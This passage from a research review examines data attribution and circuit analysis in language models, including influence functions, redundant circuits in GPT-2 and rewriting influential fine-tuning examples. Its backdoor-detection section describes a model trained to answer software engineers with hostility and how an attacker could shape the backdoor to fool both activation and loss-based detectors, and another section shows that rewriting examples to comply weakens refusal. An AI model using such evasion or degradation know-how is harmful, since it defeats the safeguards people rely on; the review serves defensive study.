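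They also argue that damping makes the inverse Hessian close to a multiple of the identity matrix, so correcting for curvature adds little. That is true only in flat directions. With a damping of 0.1, the inverse is 10 in a direction with no curvature but 0.099 in one with a curvature of 10. They did not test EK-FAC, and Hong and colleagues found that better curvature estimates consistently improved predictions of retraining in small networks. It remains to be tested whether better estimates would make influence functions work in the large models where they failed.

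### Many circuits can explain one behaviour

Circuits have a different problem because the usual tests can accept many of them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested every possible subnetwork and found 85 that gave all the right answers on their own. These subnetworks had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each as logic gates, or about 45,500 in total.

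These interpretations can describe different algorithms. For example, XOR can be computed as "either input, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". When Méloux and colleagues started from two candidate algorithms instead, they found 159 ways to match them to the network, and in every case changing the units had the effect that the matched algorithm predicted.

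The median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two units to five. It fell when one network had to learn several logic gates at once, so a more demanding training task may reduce the number of explanations that fit. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they place the same algorithm in different units, so these counts overstate the number of possible algorithms.

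In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2. One of their tasks was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They searched for sets of connections that could do the task with all other connections set to zero, and penalized each new search for reusing connections from earlier ones. Two sets, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both reached 100% accuracy but shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of their union.

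This overlap is larger than expected by chance, although the paper describes it as close to chance. The model has about 32,500 connections, and two random sets of these sizes would share only about 46. The sets still differ greatly, but 11 connections appeared in every set across 20 searches, where none would be expected by chance, and those 11 alone gave over 90% accuracy.

Three connections from this core reached 86.7% accuracy on their own. In the full model, removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two cut it to about 31%. Testing connections one at a time would have missed their importance, just as leaving out one of two near-identical documents can hide the importance of both. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that even these connections are dispensable, because they found accurate sets without them for each of the task's two word orders, though none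 for both orders together.

A stricter criterion made the results more consistent. With another search method, two circuits could overlap by as little as 6% when they only had to score the right name higher. When they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for its whole vocabulary, every pair overlapped by at least 34%. Evidence about training could narrow the choice of circuit further if removing certain data weakened one candidate and left another intact.

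### When does agreement add support?

Suppose that a data method and a circuit method each give the right yes-or-no verdict 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right in 64% of cases and both are wrong in 4%. They agree in 68% of cases, and when they agree they are right $64/68 = 94\%$ of the time. If they make all the same errors, they always agree and are right only 80% of the time. In general, if $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors,

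$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agree}) = \frac{0.64 + 0.16\rho}{0.68 + 0.32\rho}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$, the probability is 86%.

Agreement between the methods helps readers know which verdicts to trust, but it does not raise accuracy over all cases. If their errors are independent, the methods disagree 32% of the time, and choosing between them at random in those cases gives an overall accuracy of 80%, the same as either method alone.

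Methods that combine data and mechanism are unlikely to have independent errors, because their parts often use the same gradients, sampled weights or influence estimates. Mechanistic Data Attribution measures both a head's function and a text's effect with gradients over the same weights. Choosing the wrong head, or a checkpoint from after the head formed, makes both parts of the explanation less reliable. Susceptibilities use one set of sampled weights to estimate how every head responds to every token. *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses influence to weight the data for activation steering, so an error in the curvature can also affect the steering. Retraining is a more independent check because it doesn't use the gradients or samples used to make the prediction.

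Induction heads provide the best direct evidence for joint explanations. Three studies (Chen, Luo and Pan; Lee and colleagues; Wang and Murfet) selected data in different ways, and in each, changing the weight of repeated patterns changed how induction heads formed. But all three measured the heads by prefix matching, in models with at most 160 million parameters, and earlier work had already given them reason to expect that repetition would matter. Other results are more mixed. Concept directions were better targets than a model's answers in some tests but not in others. One patterning dataset favoured the intended algorithm but did not make its rival more complex, although the theory had predicted that it would.

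Both parts of a joint explanation can also be right while the link between them is wrong. Suppose a model copies from context with 90% accuracy. Removing repetitive texts from its training data lowers this to 70%, and disabling its induction heads throughout training lowers it to 60%. If the texts help only through the heads, making both changes should still give 60%, but accuracy might fall to 40% if the texts help through other parts of the network. None of the three induction-head studies tested both changes together.

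### Changing the answers in influential examples

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether influential examples are good targets for intervention. (Three of them also developed Mechanistic Data Attribution.) They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and studied abstention, where a model declines to answer a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to rank the fine-tuning examples by their influence on 300 abstentions. They then took the top and bottom 2.5% of the ranking and retrained after deleting those examples, doubling their weight, or rewriting their answers.

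Influence scores are meant to predict the effects of reweighting, but deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak, unstable effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Other weights did not produce a consistent pattern either. Rewriting the answers in these examples worked much better. Changing them to abstentions made the models abstain more, and changing them to direct answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than those of rewriting random examples.

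They repeated the experiment with refusals of harmful requests in OLMo 2 7B. The table gives scores on the HarmBench safety test, where higher is safer. Training on the unmodified data gave a score of 0.841.

| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to help refusal | Predicted to harm refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Doubled in weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
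| Rewritten as refusals | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |
| Rewritten to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

Doubling the supposedly helpful examples lowered the score, and doubling the supposedly harmful ones raised it. Rewriting examples to show compliance had by far the largest effect, especially for those predicted to help. Rewriting these lowered the score more than rewriting random examples did, but only slightly more on one set of harmful jailbreak prompts. Rewriting the supposedly helpful examples as refusals also made the model refuse more harmless requests.

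The success of rewriting shows that influence scores can be used to find examples whose answers are worth replacing, but not that the original examples caused the behaviour. Rewriting the answer to an unanswerable question as an abstention is a good way to teach abstention, whatever the original answer taught. This would also explain why rewriting often worked for examples at both ends of the ranking.

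Luo and colleagues also compared the influence ranking with a direction in the model's activations that represents unanswerability. Examples from both ends of the ranking lay further along this direction than the average training example. The ranking and the direction therefore both identified these examples as relevant, but the predictions about reweighting them still failed. Two methods identifying the same examples as relevant is much weaker evidence than two methods predicting the same effect from a particular change.

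The two methods also selected different examples. The examples furthest along the direction worked about as well as the influential ones when rewritten to encourage answering, but had little effect when rewritten as abstentions. Luo and colleagues suggest that many of them already contained abstentions. Influence scores therefore provided information that the direction did not, though the experiment did not test whether ranking examples by both would work better than using either alone.

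### Detecting a mechanism without explaining it

Using data attribution to detect unusual mechanisms gives more encouraging results. Lyons Keenan and colleagues' backdoor detector checks an input's losses against those on trusted examples. They compared it with four methods that look for unusual activations.

One test used a Gemma 2 2B model trained to respond with hostility whenever a user's biography suggested a software engineer. The activation methods ranked a backdoored input as more suspicious than a clean one between 45% and 76% of the time, compared with 98% for the loss-based detector. When training had disguised the backdoor's activations, the best activation method reached 91% and the loss-based detector reached 100%.

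This is strong evidence that responses to weight changes contain information that the activation methods missed. But the attacker had trained the model to defeat only the activation methods. In a harder test, the attacker would also train the backdoor so that its losses followed those on trusted examples.

Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose using both kinds of detector together, with an activation monitor passing suspicious inputs to the other method, which takes more compute. They describe the two signals as independent but leave measuring the correlation between the detectors' errors to future work. Without that measurement, nobody can calculate how much more to trust a warning from both detectors than a warning from one. The gain could also differ between attacks, since an attack designed to fool both detectors would make their errors more correlated.

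To turn a detection into a joint explanation, researchers would still have to find the circuit and the training examples responsible, and show by retraining that those examples created that circuit.

### A decisive experiment

No study appears to have compared the predictions of data-only, mechanism-only and joint explanations on the same held-out retraining runs, with equal compute for each. Small models would be the best place to start, particularly on tasks like bracket matching, where two known algorithms fit the training data equally well.

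An independent group would choose changes to the data, such as deleting, repeating or rewriting groups of examples, or moving them to another stage of training. Before anyone ran the experiments, three teams would predict how each change would affect a chosen internal structure and the model's behaviour on new inputs. They would also predict how the model would behave with that structure disabled.

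The data-only team could use influence functions and simple statistics, such as counts of repeated pairs. The mechanism-only team could study circuits and checkpoints. It could predict which data matter by finding the examples on which a circuit improves the model's predictions. The joint team would have to divide the same budget between the two kinds of evidence. Equal budgets matter because a data-only team with the compute that Wang and Murfet used for susceptibilities could run hundreds of trial retrainings.

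The changes should include cases where simple scores fail, such as redundant groups of examples and datasets close to the size at which a model switches from memorizing to generalizing. They should also include groups that have no effect, to penalize methods that find a cause for everything. Some of the target structures should be new to all three teams, so that none can rely on what researchers already know about induction heads.

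Each team would attach a probability to every prediction, because agreement helps mainly by showing which predictions to trust. Under conventional statistical standards, distinguishing 94% accuracy from 80% would take roughly 50 cases in which the data and mechanism methods agree. If the two methods' errors were independent, getting 50 agreements would take about 75 changes to the data. Retraining with five seeds for each change would take about 375 runs, which is feasible for small models, since Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each of their bracket datasets.

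Joint explanations should help most when different mechanisms produce the same behaviour on the training data but different behaviour on new inputs. If joint explanations predict the behaviour on those new inputs no better than data-only explanations, adding the mechanism has not made attribution more reliable, even if it has made the results easier to understand.
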